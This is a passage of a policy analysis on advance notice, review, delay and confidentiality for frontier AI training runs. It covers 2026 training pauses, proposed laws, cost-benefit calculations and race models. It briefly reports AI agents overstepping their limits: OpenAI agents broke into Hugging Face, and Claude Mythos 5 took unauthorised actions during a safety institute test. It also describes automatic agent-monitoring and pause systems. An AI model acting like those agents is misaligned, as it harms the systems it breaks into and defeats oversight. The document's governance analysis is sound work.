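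This view is right about what a model can do, but it is less convincing as a reason to do nothing earlier, because testing a checkpoint in April requires testers, access and a secure place to work, all of which someone has to arrange beforehand. It would be sensible to hold a short review of security, data, monitoring and the test schedule before pretraining, and a much longer review of the checkpoints. Reinforcement learning probably deserves its own review, as OpenAI now proposes, since the developer knows far more about the model by then and much of the risk is still to come.

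### Who could carry out the review

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists four things a government recipient needs: the ability to keep secrets, the technical skill to understand the reports, the legal authority and organisation to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. It says governments would have to develop this new combination of capabilities, and suggests dividing the work. A cybersecurity agency could read the parts about hacking and a biosecurity agency the parts about biology. Outside specialists could fill gaps, provided they can protect the information and are good at spotting how a system might fail.

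Evaluators such as METR have the technical skill but no legal authority. In the Hugging Face investigation, the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with more than a thousand full transcripts of agents' work and unusually generous access to models that helped them analyse the data. They took no payment from the company. But the agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training and the quality of OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR has since called for companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those findings would help whoever reviewed the next training plan decide what to ask.

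Auditors are better suited to checking whether a company did what it promised. Before a run, an auditor could confirm that the security measures in the plan exist and that the person named as able to stop training really has that power. Judging whether the tests would catch a deceptive model takes different skills, so an auditor would need to hire evaluators or rely on their work.

Insurers could have a role too, because a company that wants cover has a reason to answer their questions. An insurer might charge less if the developer secured its weights before training, or refuse to cover tests with the safeguards switched off unless the sandbox met a certain standard. Setting a price would be difficult because there have been few large losses to learn from. An insurer can also cap what it pays, so its interests would only partly overlap with the public's, and it may care little about a disaster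 far above the cap.

The number of staff needed depends mostly on whether the reviewer stays involved after training begins. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, which gives a rough idea of the workload, although the forecast leaves out unreleased models. If four people spent four weeks on each plan, 16 reviews would take 256 person-weeks, or about six full-time staff. Following every run closely would take many more: Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, and 16 projects of that size would need nearly 40 full-time staff.

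Even the smaller team could be hard to recruit. It would need people who have run large training jobs, secured computing clusters and tested models for dangerous skills, and AI developers compete for all of them. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and others, concludes that California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, although that law requires much less of officials than a review of training plans would. A government that started receiving notices next year could begin by reviewing security and test schedules, for which it could borrow staff from cybersecurity agencies, and have outside evaluators judge forecasts until it had hired its own.

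## Delaying, conditioning or stopping a run

A reviewer who finds a serious problem in a training plan can recommend changes, but the developer can ignore them unless someone has the legal power to require them. A government could respond in several ways, from asking more questions to forbidding the run. Most of these responses would need powers that no government yet has.

### Five responses and the powers they need

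| Response | Legal power it needs | Who has that power in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Power to demand information | The EU, over companies that sell models there. The United States, under the Defense Production Act, though no current rule uses it for training plans |
| Require better security or tests first | Power to set binding conditions on a run | The EU in part: its security and evaluation duties cover models meant for its market, but nobody has to approve a run |
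| Limit the size | A legal ceiling on computation, or power to ration chips | No government for runs at home. US export controls limit the chips that some foreign developers can buy |
| Delay | A compulsory waiting period, or power to issue a temporary stop order | No government under a law written for training |
| Prohibit | A licensing system or a ban | No government under a law written for training |

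The EU can put more pressure on a developer than the table suggests. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk and, if that fails, keep the model off the European market. But a developer training in Texas could still finish the run and sell the model elsewhere. In the United States, a court can order a company to stop breaking the law, but no federal law prohibits large training runs. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend one, but it is still in committee. China's published rules on generative AI mainly cover services for the public, though its government could presumably stop a Chinese company's run without a special law.

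These responses overlap. If a government requires a secure site and the site isn't ready by 1 March, the condition becomes a delay. A size limit may also only pause a run. Suppose a regulator initially capped the invented developer's run at 10^26 FLOP. Training would stop after about 29 days, testers would examine the checkpoint, and the developer could continue if the results were acceptable. The regulator would then base its decision on a measurement instead of a forecast.

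A limit could also apply to a company's whole research effort. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. The company would log every job on its chips and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen don't think such logs could verify a slowdown by themselves, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. This kind of cap doesn't require forecasting what any particular run will produce, but it would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research.

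### Thirty-day waits in merger and drug law

American law already uses waiting periods in fields where mistakes are hard to undo. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size (roughly $130 million in 2026) must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials do nothing, the deal can go ahead. If they have concerns, they send a "second request" for documents. Supplying these often takes months, and the companies must then wait another 30 days. In fiscal 2023, companies reported 1,805 deals and officials sent second requests in 37 cases, about 2%. The share has mostly been between 1.5% and 3% over the past decade. To block a deal, the government normally still has to persuade a court.

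Drug trials work in a similar way. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". FDA staff reviewed about 1,400 applications from 2013 and found that the agency had put roughly 9% on hold. Grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to participants and too little information to judge that risk. The second ground gives companies a reason not to leave information out.

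Under both systems, the project may start if officials do nothing by the deadline, an arrangement that would suit training runs. The FDA can still halt a trial already under way, and the government can still challenge a merger after the waiting period has ended. The wait also causes little delay if the company files early. If the invented developer filed on 1 December, a 30-day wait would end two months before the planned start.

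The drug rule on missing information would be much harder to copy. The FDA can expect a company to have tested a drug on animals, and has decades of experience judging what those results mean for people. Nobody can supply comparable evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet. If a regulator could stop any run whose risks were uncertain, it could stop practically all of them, and the waiting period would amount to a licensing requirement. A workable rule would have to list what a complete notice contains. The regulator could then hold a run only if something on the list was missing or the regulator found a specific problem, such as weak protection of the weights.

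There would also be far fewer filings. With 16 large runs a year, the merger rate would produce a second request about every three years, and the drug rate would produce about three holds every two years. A regulator wouldn't have to screen thousands of filings to find the few worth examining closely. But it would gain experience slowly, and each decision would concern one of a handful of powerful companies.

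### Pauses after the summer's incidents

The AI training pauses that companies disclosed in 2026 were all their own decisions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

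*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI then both built systems to stop agents automatically. OpenAI's system alerts staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

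These pauses show that a developer can interrupt training and resume it, and will do so if alarmed enough. But the companies paused after something had gone wrong, in response to the behaviour of models they already had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

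The incidents also led to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed by early August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They acknowledged that competition kept any company from slowing down alone.

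The letter was a request for the means to slow down, and signing it did not commit anyone to stopping a particular run. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The closest real case to an intervention before training came four months later. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. The company had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident,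 or credible worry about one, had caused the delay.

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

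Amodei's one condition was that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He doesn't seem to have published criteria for judging that progress. The delay also has a large exception for smaller-scale research. Amodei wrote that this research was continuing and would let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay", in a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

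Anthropic made this decision alone. No regulator asked for it, and none can make the company keep to it. The public learned of the postponement on the last day of November, when the original start date had already passed or was about to. Some of the coverage mistook the six-week postponement for a delay in releasing a model, as Johnson (2026) did in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had also paused some releases and restricted the internal use of one model, but these were separate decisions about models it had already trained.

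Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors approved of the delay.

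The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay's effect on when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median effect of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

A company that starts a run six weeks late loses less than six weeks of progress, probably mainly because research continues during the delay. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve threefold a year. At that rate, the delayed run can use methods about 14% better than those available on the original date, so the resulting model may be somewhat better than the one it replaces. The chips can also do other useful work in the meantime.

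The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its security and alignment before the weights existed. If the extra work prevents a theft in February, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have otherwise. If security is much the same in January, the delay will have achieved only about two or three days of postponement.

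### What Amodei wants Congress to require

In the same essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI companies. The first is closest to a review before training. Companies would have to assess the risks, including those from poor security and monitoring, each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

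The second is compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, but would have to follow a defined procedure so that officials could not make arbitrary decisions in secret. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

The fourth is a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a trial version of this limit.

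Under the fifth proposal, an agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on research computing because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Johnson reports that he suggested a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was needed.

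In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train. That seems right, although companies would not ordinarily have to apply for permission. Amodei doesn't list advance notice separately, but the government could hardly use the power to block a run unless it knew the run was coming. The risk assessment could serve as the notice if the law required companies to send it to an agency some weeks before the run starts.

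His waiting period instead restricts how a developer uses a finished model. Suppose the invented developer finishes its model on 1 September. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, it could not use the model for research on more capable successors until 15 September. Under a 60-day rule it would wait until 31 October, and under a 90-day rule until 30 November. During the wait, safety staff could work with the model, but someone could also steal it. The company could also start another large run on 10 September if it had designed that run with older models. Advance notice would reveal the second run but would not limit how the company used the first model.

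The AI Futures Project expects more from the waiting period than from the pretraining delay. In its model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. But these figures assume that the wait applies to every improved model from then on, whereas Anthropic's delay affects one run, so they don't show that a single 14-day wait is worth more than a single six-week delay.

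Lifland supports giving the government power to block runs, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interest against their own. He warns that nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to avoid contested decisions. He prefers a cap on research computing, which an agency could apply without judging how dangerous each model would be.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, on the same day as Amodei's essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. According to Parekh, OpenAI didn't propose a role for government, a waiting period or any means of enforcement. Parekh also reports that OpenAI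 disclosed a second pause, in September, in training its most capable models.

### What a forecast can justify

Two rough calculations show why the right response depends so much on how reliable the evidence is. The inputs are invented, because nobody knows what share of large runs would produce a dangerous model or how often forecasters would identify one.

Take 1,000 planned runs, of which 5%, or 50, are dangerous. Suppose a forecast made before training catches 60% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 20% of the rest:

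Dangerous runs flagged: 0.60 × 50 = 30

Harmless runs flagged: 0.20 × 950 = 190

Share of flagged runs that are dangerous: 30 / (30 + 190) ≈ 14%

The forecast is useful, since a flagged run is nearly three times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. But a government that stopped every flagged run would stop about six harmless ones for each dangerous one, and would still let 20 dangerous runs go ahead. Even if a better forecast caught 80% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flagged only 10% of the others, only 30% of the flagged runs would be dangerous. False alarms outnumber correct ones mainly because dangerous runs are rare in the example. If 20% of runs were dangerous, 43% of the runs flagged by the original forecast would be dangerous.

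The cost of a delay is easier to estimate. If the developer has 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, six weeks cost:

100,000 × $2 × 24 × 42 ≈ $202 million

That cost assumes the chips stand idle, but the developer can usually use them to run experiments or serve customers. If the other work is worth 80% as much as the training run, the net cost falls to about $40 million. Neither figure includes lost sales from a later release or ground lost to competitors, and these losses could easily be larger.

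Putting the two together gives a simple test. A delay is worthwhile if

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the flagged run is dangerous, B is the benefit of delaying a run that really is dangerous, and C is the cost of the delay. With p at 14%, B has to exceed about $1.5 billion if the chips stand idle, or about $300 million if they do other work.

B is only the harm that the intervention prevents, not all the harm that a dangerous model might cause. If a developer waits six weeks and then does the same run in the same conditions, the delay prevents very little harm. If the developer instead uses the time to fix its security, and this lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, the benefit is $1 billion. That justifies the delay at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

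Asking questions about a planned run easily passes this test. If four people review the plan for four weeks at $5,000 a week each, the review costs $80,000. That is worth spending if the review does about $590,000 of good in the one case in seven where the run is dangerous. Security conditions are also easy to justify, because a frontier model is worth stealing whether or not the forecast is right. A delay based on the forecast alone is much harder to justify, but a delay because of a specific fault can be reasonable, since the developer can fix the fault and then start.

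A temporary size limit produces better evidence. Suppose testers examine a checkpoint from each of the 220 flagged runs, and their tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. The tests would flag 27 dangerous runs and nine or ten harmless ones, so about 74% of the runs that failed both checks would be dangerous. This assumes that the tests don't make the same mistakes as the forecast, which may be too optimistic. Still, a government could defend a long suspension much more easily at 74% than at 14%.

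The test gives a different result if the possible harm is vast. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could kill most of humanity will not accept a 14% chance of one to save $200 million. But that person should also worry about the unflagged runs, since about 2.6% of them are dangerous in the example. This reasoning leads to restricting all runs above some size, which makes the forecast almost irrelevant.

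### Acting early and acting alone

Acting before a run starts has advantages, because there are no weights to steal and the developer hasn't yet spent money on the computation. By day 60 of the invented run, the developer would have used about $288 million worth of chip time. A pause at that point wouldn't waste the money, since the developer could resume from a checkpoint, but a permanent ban would. Officials may also find it easier to postpone a plan than to take a finished model away from the company that built it and the customers waiting for it.

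Opponents reply that a government acting this early punishes a company for what its model might turn out to do, and that competitors abroad keep working in the meantime. The false-alarm calculation supports the first objection when a government delays or bans a run, but much less when it asks questions or sets security conditions. On the second, Amodei says American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which they might all be safer if they slowed down together but each risks defeat if it slows down alone.

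If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right and a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the delay gains little time but also gives up very little of the lead over China, which weakens the arguments on both sides. Critics who call such a delay an empty gesture can't easily also argue that it would let China take the lead. A delay that stopped research too would gain more time and give up more of the lead.

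Slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese developers learn from American models by distillation, and might steal models or methods, so weaker American models would leave them less to copy. This argument depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

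Others think only an international agreement would make a slowdown worthwhile. Lifland argues that making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach a deal with China. If that failed, he thinks it should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Analysts at Fudan University, writing about Anthropic's proposals, also consider American and Chinese participation essential. But they describe the company's safety campaign as a way to strengthen its market position, which suggests that negotiators would have to overcome a lot of distrust.

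The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report it to an international body, which could monitor it. Countries would gather their AI chips in facilities that inspectors could check, and would ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

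That limit is very low. Llama 3 405B used 38 times as much computation as it allows, and the hypothetical developer's run would use 300 times as much. The researchers chose a strict rule because they do not trust anyone to predict which larger run would be disastrous, so the false-alarm calculation is a weak objection to their proposal. They think the agreement would have been sufficient if countries had adopted it in 2025, but acknowledge that better training methods could undermine it and that the political will does not exist.

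Their plan would change the purpose of advance notice. The largest runs would be illegal, so developers would give notice only of smaller ones. These notices would help inspectors confirm that nobody was working towards a banned system. Before governments could rely on such a treaty, they would need to be able to count chips and check declared runs, and a national notice scheme would give them practice at both.

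The argument that early action is worthwhile only with an agreement is strongest for long delays and bans, because most of their benefit disappears if another country builds the same model a few months later. It is much weaker for security conditions. Protecting a model's weights properly before 1 March makes the model harder for foreign spies to copy, which is worthwhile whether or not China agrees to anything.

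## Trade secrets, leaks and competition between developers

A notice also needs protection, because it could reveal when a run will begin, which building will hold the weights and what security that building has. The harm from a leak would depend on which details leaked, since satellite images, company filings and executives' remarks have already made some of them public.

### What each field would give away

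| Field | What outsiders can already learn | What a leak would add |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Little, unless the company announces it | Rivals could guess the release date and time their own launches; investors could trade on a delay |
| Size of the run | An upper limit, from the number of chips | How much the company is betting on one model |
| Site | Nearly everything about large buildings | Which building will hold a particular model's weights |
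| Chips | A rough count from power use, and supplier deals from filings | How many chips the company uses for training and how many for customers |
| Data | Little, except from open developers such as Meta | Which sources worked, and how much data the company has |
| Method | Very little at closed developers | Which techniques are worth copying |
| Forecast abilities | Public trends | What the company itself expects, including dangerous skills |

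The physical fields are the least sensitive. Anyone who knows that the hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips can work out that three months of training would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. But fields can reveal more together than separately. A rival that learns the exact amount of computation and the number of active parameters, here a trillion, can use the formula C = 6ND to calculate that the training data comes to 50 trillion tokens, even if the notice omits that figure.

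Rivals would gain most from a notice's description of the training method. A short description of a new technique might save them months of trying alternatives, though it wouldn't be enough to let them copy it. Investors would care more about the start date, which would give them a rough idea of when a new product will bring in revenue.

An intelligence service could use the training run's site, end date and security measures to plan a theft. MIRI, which later drafted the treaty described above, proposed three tiers of secrecy (MIRI, 2024). The most secret tier would cover the location of weights, details of cybersecurity and new algorithms. The middle tier would cover test results, which selected agencies could share, and the lowest would cover harmless general information.

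### What trade bodies said in 2024

On 11 October 2024, the last day for comments, three trade bodies raised objections to the Commerce Department's draft rule. None opposed reporting outright, but all thought four filings a year were too many. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted one, while CCIA, in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) wanted one or two. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. All three said the official estimate of about 333 hours a year per company was too low. The Chamber pointed out that computing, testing, legal and business teams would all have to contribute.

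They may be right about the hours, but the cost is small either way. A company that needed 1,000 hours at $200 an hour would pay $200,000 a year, while renting the hypothetical developer's chips for one run would cost about $416 million. In *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024), the law firm Freshfields didn't expect a significant cost for established companies and was more concerned that the reports could lead to new export controls.

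Fewer filings would also make the notice much less useful. If companies filed only on 15 April and listed their plans for the next six months, a run starting on 1 March would not appear in any filing before it began. With filings in April and October, a run planned well ahead could first appear anywhere from a day to six months before it began, instead of three to six months.

MIRI supported quarterly filing and wanted an extra report within about a week of a company deciding on a large run it hadn't listed. The extra report would also remove the temptation to start a risky run just after a filing. The think tank IAPS warned that quarterly reports could miss sudden breakthroughs. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked for reports of unforeseen dangerous abilities within a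 week of discovery.

The trade bodies had a stronger case on storage. The draft rule told companies to file by email, and SIIA noted that sending an encrypted attachment and its password in separate emails gives little protection once someone has broken into the inbox. The worry was realistic, since in 2023 Chinese hackers had read the email of Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary whose department wrote the rule. SIIA proposed a secure portal and isolated storage. Supporters of reporting had no reason to disagree, and MIRI itself warned that leaks would be a serious security risk.

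The two sides disagreed more about how much to collect. CCIA and SIIA wanted the Department to ask only for essential data, and SIIA warned that officials might be overwhelmed by the rest. MIRI argued in effect that sensitive information should be guarded carefully, but that its sensitivity doesn't justify accepting reports that lack detail. It suggested asking for new training techniques, unpublished breakthroughs, internal forecasts and details of employees who had recently left. Chaudhry wanted the raw data from safety tests. A file with all of this from every leading developer would be one of the most valuable targets in the industry, and officials could check a site's security or arrange for testers without most of it.

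The Center for Data Innovation (2024) feared that central reporting would discourage open-source developers. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

### How the law protects a notice

The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) covers information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks officials to keep confidential. An official who wilfully discloses it faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that wilfully fails to report faces the same penalties.

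The clause has three gaps. First, it punishes only wilful disclosure, so an official who carelessly lost a file would not commit this offence. Second, the President can lift the secrecy on grounds of national defence. Third, the clause doesn't mention other agencies. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred sharing one price-control agency's files with most of the government, but it removed that paragraph in 1992. Without similar wording today, the Commerce Department could argue that it may pass a training notice to the Pentagon.

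The Chamber and CCIA also asked the Department to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and SIIA asked it to clarify whether they would be exempt. The Federal Register notice promised confidentiality but didn't mention the Act. The law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. Most of a training notice would qualify, though a parameter count the company had already made public might not. The exemption doesn't allow agencies to withhold records from Congress.

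Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. But it also allows them to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. The Commission's public list of models with systemic risk could also reveal an unannounced run if a model appeared there as soon as the developer gave notice, so the Commission would have to wait before publishing the entry.

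Listed companies also have duties to investors. In the United States, if a company gives important unpublished information to certain investors or market professionals, Regulation FD requires it to make that information public. A confidential notice to a regulator doesn't trigger that rule, but it does give officials inside information, which federal law forbids them to trade on. A company would also need to keep its notice consistent with its public statements. If it told a regulator about a three-month delay while assuring investors that everything was on schedule, it could face a lawsuit.

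Competition law matters most when developers learn of each other's plans. Filing a notice with a government does not require rivals to agree on anything. But if companies exchanged start dates and then all delayed their runs, customers could accuse them of agreeing to limit supply. The Defense Production Act gives a legal defence to companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government, so a joint slowdown might be lawful if officials organised it. Without such approval, keeping each notice within the agency that receives it would be safer.

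### A government that is customer, regulator and opponent

These protections depend on the government's good faith, which Anthropic had reason to doubt in 2026. The company's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to remove those limits. In February he gave the company a Friday deadline to agree and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it refused, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

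President Biden used the same Act to require reports on training. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that Biden relied on the power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use the far stronger power to compel contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. But if a notice listed 100,000 chips, with the site and dates, officials would know exactly what they could try to allocate.

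Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The courts reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reports. The government told the appeals court in Washington that her ruling didn't affect the other designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

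The appeals court majority thought the designation of Anthropic was reasonable because an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. The government remained a potential customer throughout the dispute. When its lawyers defended the designation in May, officials were working out how to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

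The dispute concerned the use of finished models, and there is no public evidence that officials used the 2024 survey answers in it. But Covington & Burling had already told contractors in *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024) that the survey might identify capabilities the government was eager to buy. A company that expects its notice to help the government in negotiations will disclose as little as the law permits.

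Congress could reduce this distrust by limiting what officials may do with a notice, as well as who may see it. Census law, for example, forbids officials to use a company's answers for anything but statistics. A similar clause could stop the Pentagon from using training notices in purchasing decisions or contract disputes. The clause would be easier to enforce if the notices went to an agency that buys no AI for the military. But officials with a good reason to use the information, such as those planning military cyber defences, would then have to go through another agency.

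### Whether disclosure speeds up a race

Even an honest recipient might do harm by letting rivals learn of each other's plans. The best-known analysis is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum m, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so greater safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

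A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − h if a rival wins safely. The number h measures the enmity between teams. At h = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With n teams, the level of safety in equilibrium depends on what they know:

Teams know no one's capability, including their own: s = m/(nh)

Each team knows only its own: s = c/(1 + h(n − 1))

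Everyone knows everyone's: the leader chooses s = (lead over the second team)/h

In each case s cannot exceed 1. The last formula reflects the fact that if the leader uses too much of its lead on safety, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own.

For two teams, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

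| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1, m = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| h = 0.5, m = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| h = 1, m = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In all three cases, the teams are safest when they know nothing. But real developers already know much about their own capabilities, so a published notice would move them from the third column to the fourth. This makes no difference in the first case, lowers the risk in the second and raises it in the third. The headline result is therefore weaker evidence against advance notice than it first appears.

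*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model so that a small lead makes victory more likely but not certain. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that small leads matter a lot. Learning about rivals gives teams less reason to cut safety if they turn out to be far apart, and more if they turn out to be close. The overall effect depends on how close the rivals are likely to be and how decisive the race is.

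In both models, safety slows a team down, teams know the odds, and they can't make enforceable promises. Under these assumptions, publishing exact plans looks riskiest among the leading American companies, which are close competitors. But a notice contains the planned amount of computation, which is only a rough guide to capability, and rivals learn nothing from a confidential notice unless it leaks.

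The assumptions may also be wrong. Rivals who lack information can overestimate one another, as American officials did in the late 1950s when they feared a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist. If companies want to slow down together, each needs shared information for some assurance that the others have done so. Neither model includes such a bargain. There seems to be no direct evidence on how developers respond to rivals' training notices, since no scheme has published any notices.

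### Notice between rival states

In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share military plans by notifying each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, including in tests. The launching country gives the planned date, launch area and landing area at least 24 hours ahead. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short postponement doesn't require a new one. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue to send these notices.

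The agreement requires very little disclosure and clearly benefits both sides. The launching country doesn't have to explain the missile's design or the purpose of the test, and the other side's satellites and radar would probably detect the launch anyway. The notice makes it less likely that someone will mistake a test for an attack.

A training run is harder to see than a missile launch and doesn't require a response within minutes. A notice from Washington to Beijing might therefore cause alarm instead of preventing it, because it could reveal a run that Chinese officials had not known about without giving them a way to check its size. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile launch notices is more useful as a model for the format. Two governments that wanted to build trust could start by exchanging the month, country and rough size of each very large run, leaving out methods and abilities.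 This exchange would do little to slow a race, but it would give them practice before they negotiated limits.

### Protective designs and what they cost

The simplest protection is to ask for less information. A notice with only the start date, approximate size, site, state of security and test schedule would leave out the secrets that rivals want most, but also information that a reviewer might need. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the training objectives might have prompted useful questions, but they are part of the training method, which this notice would omit.

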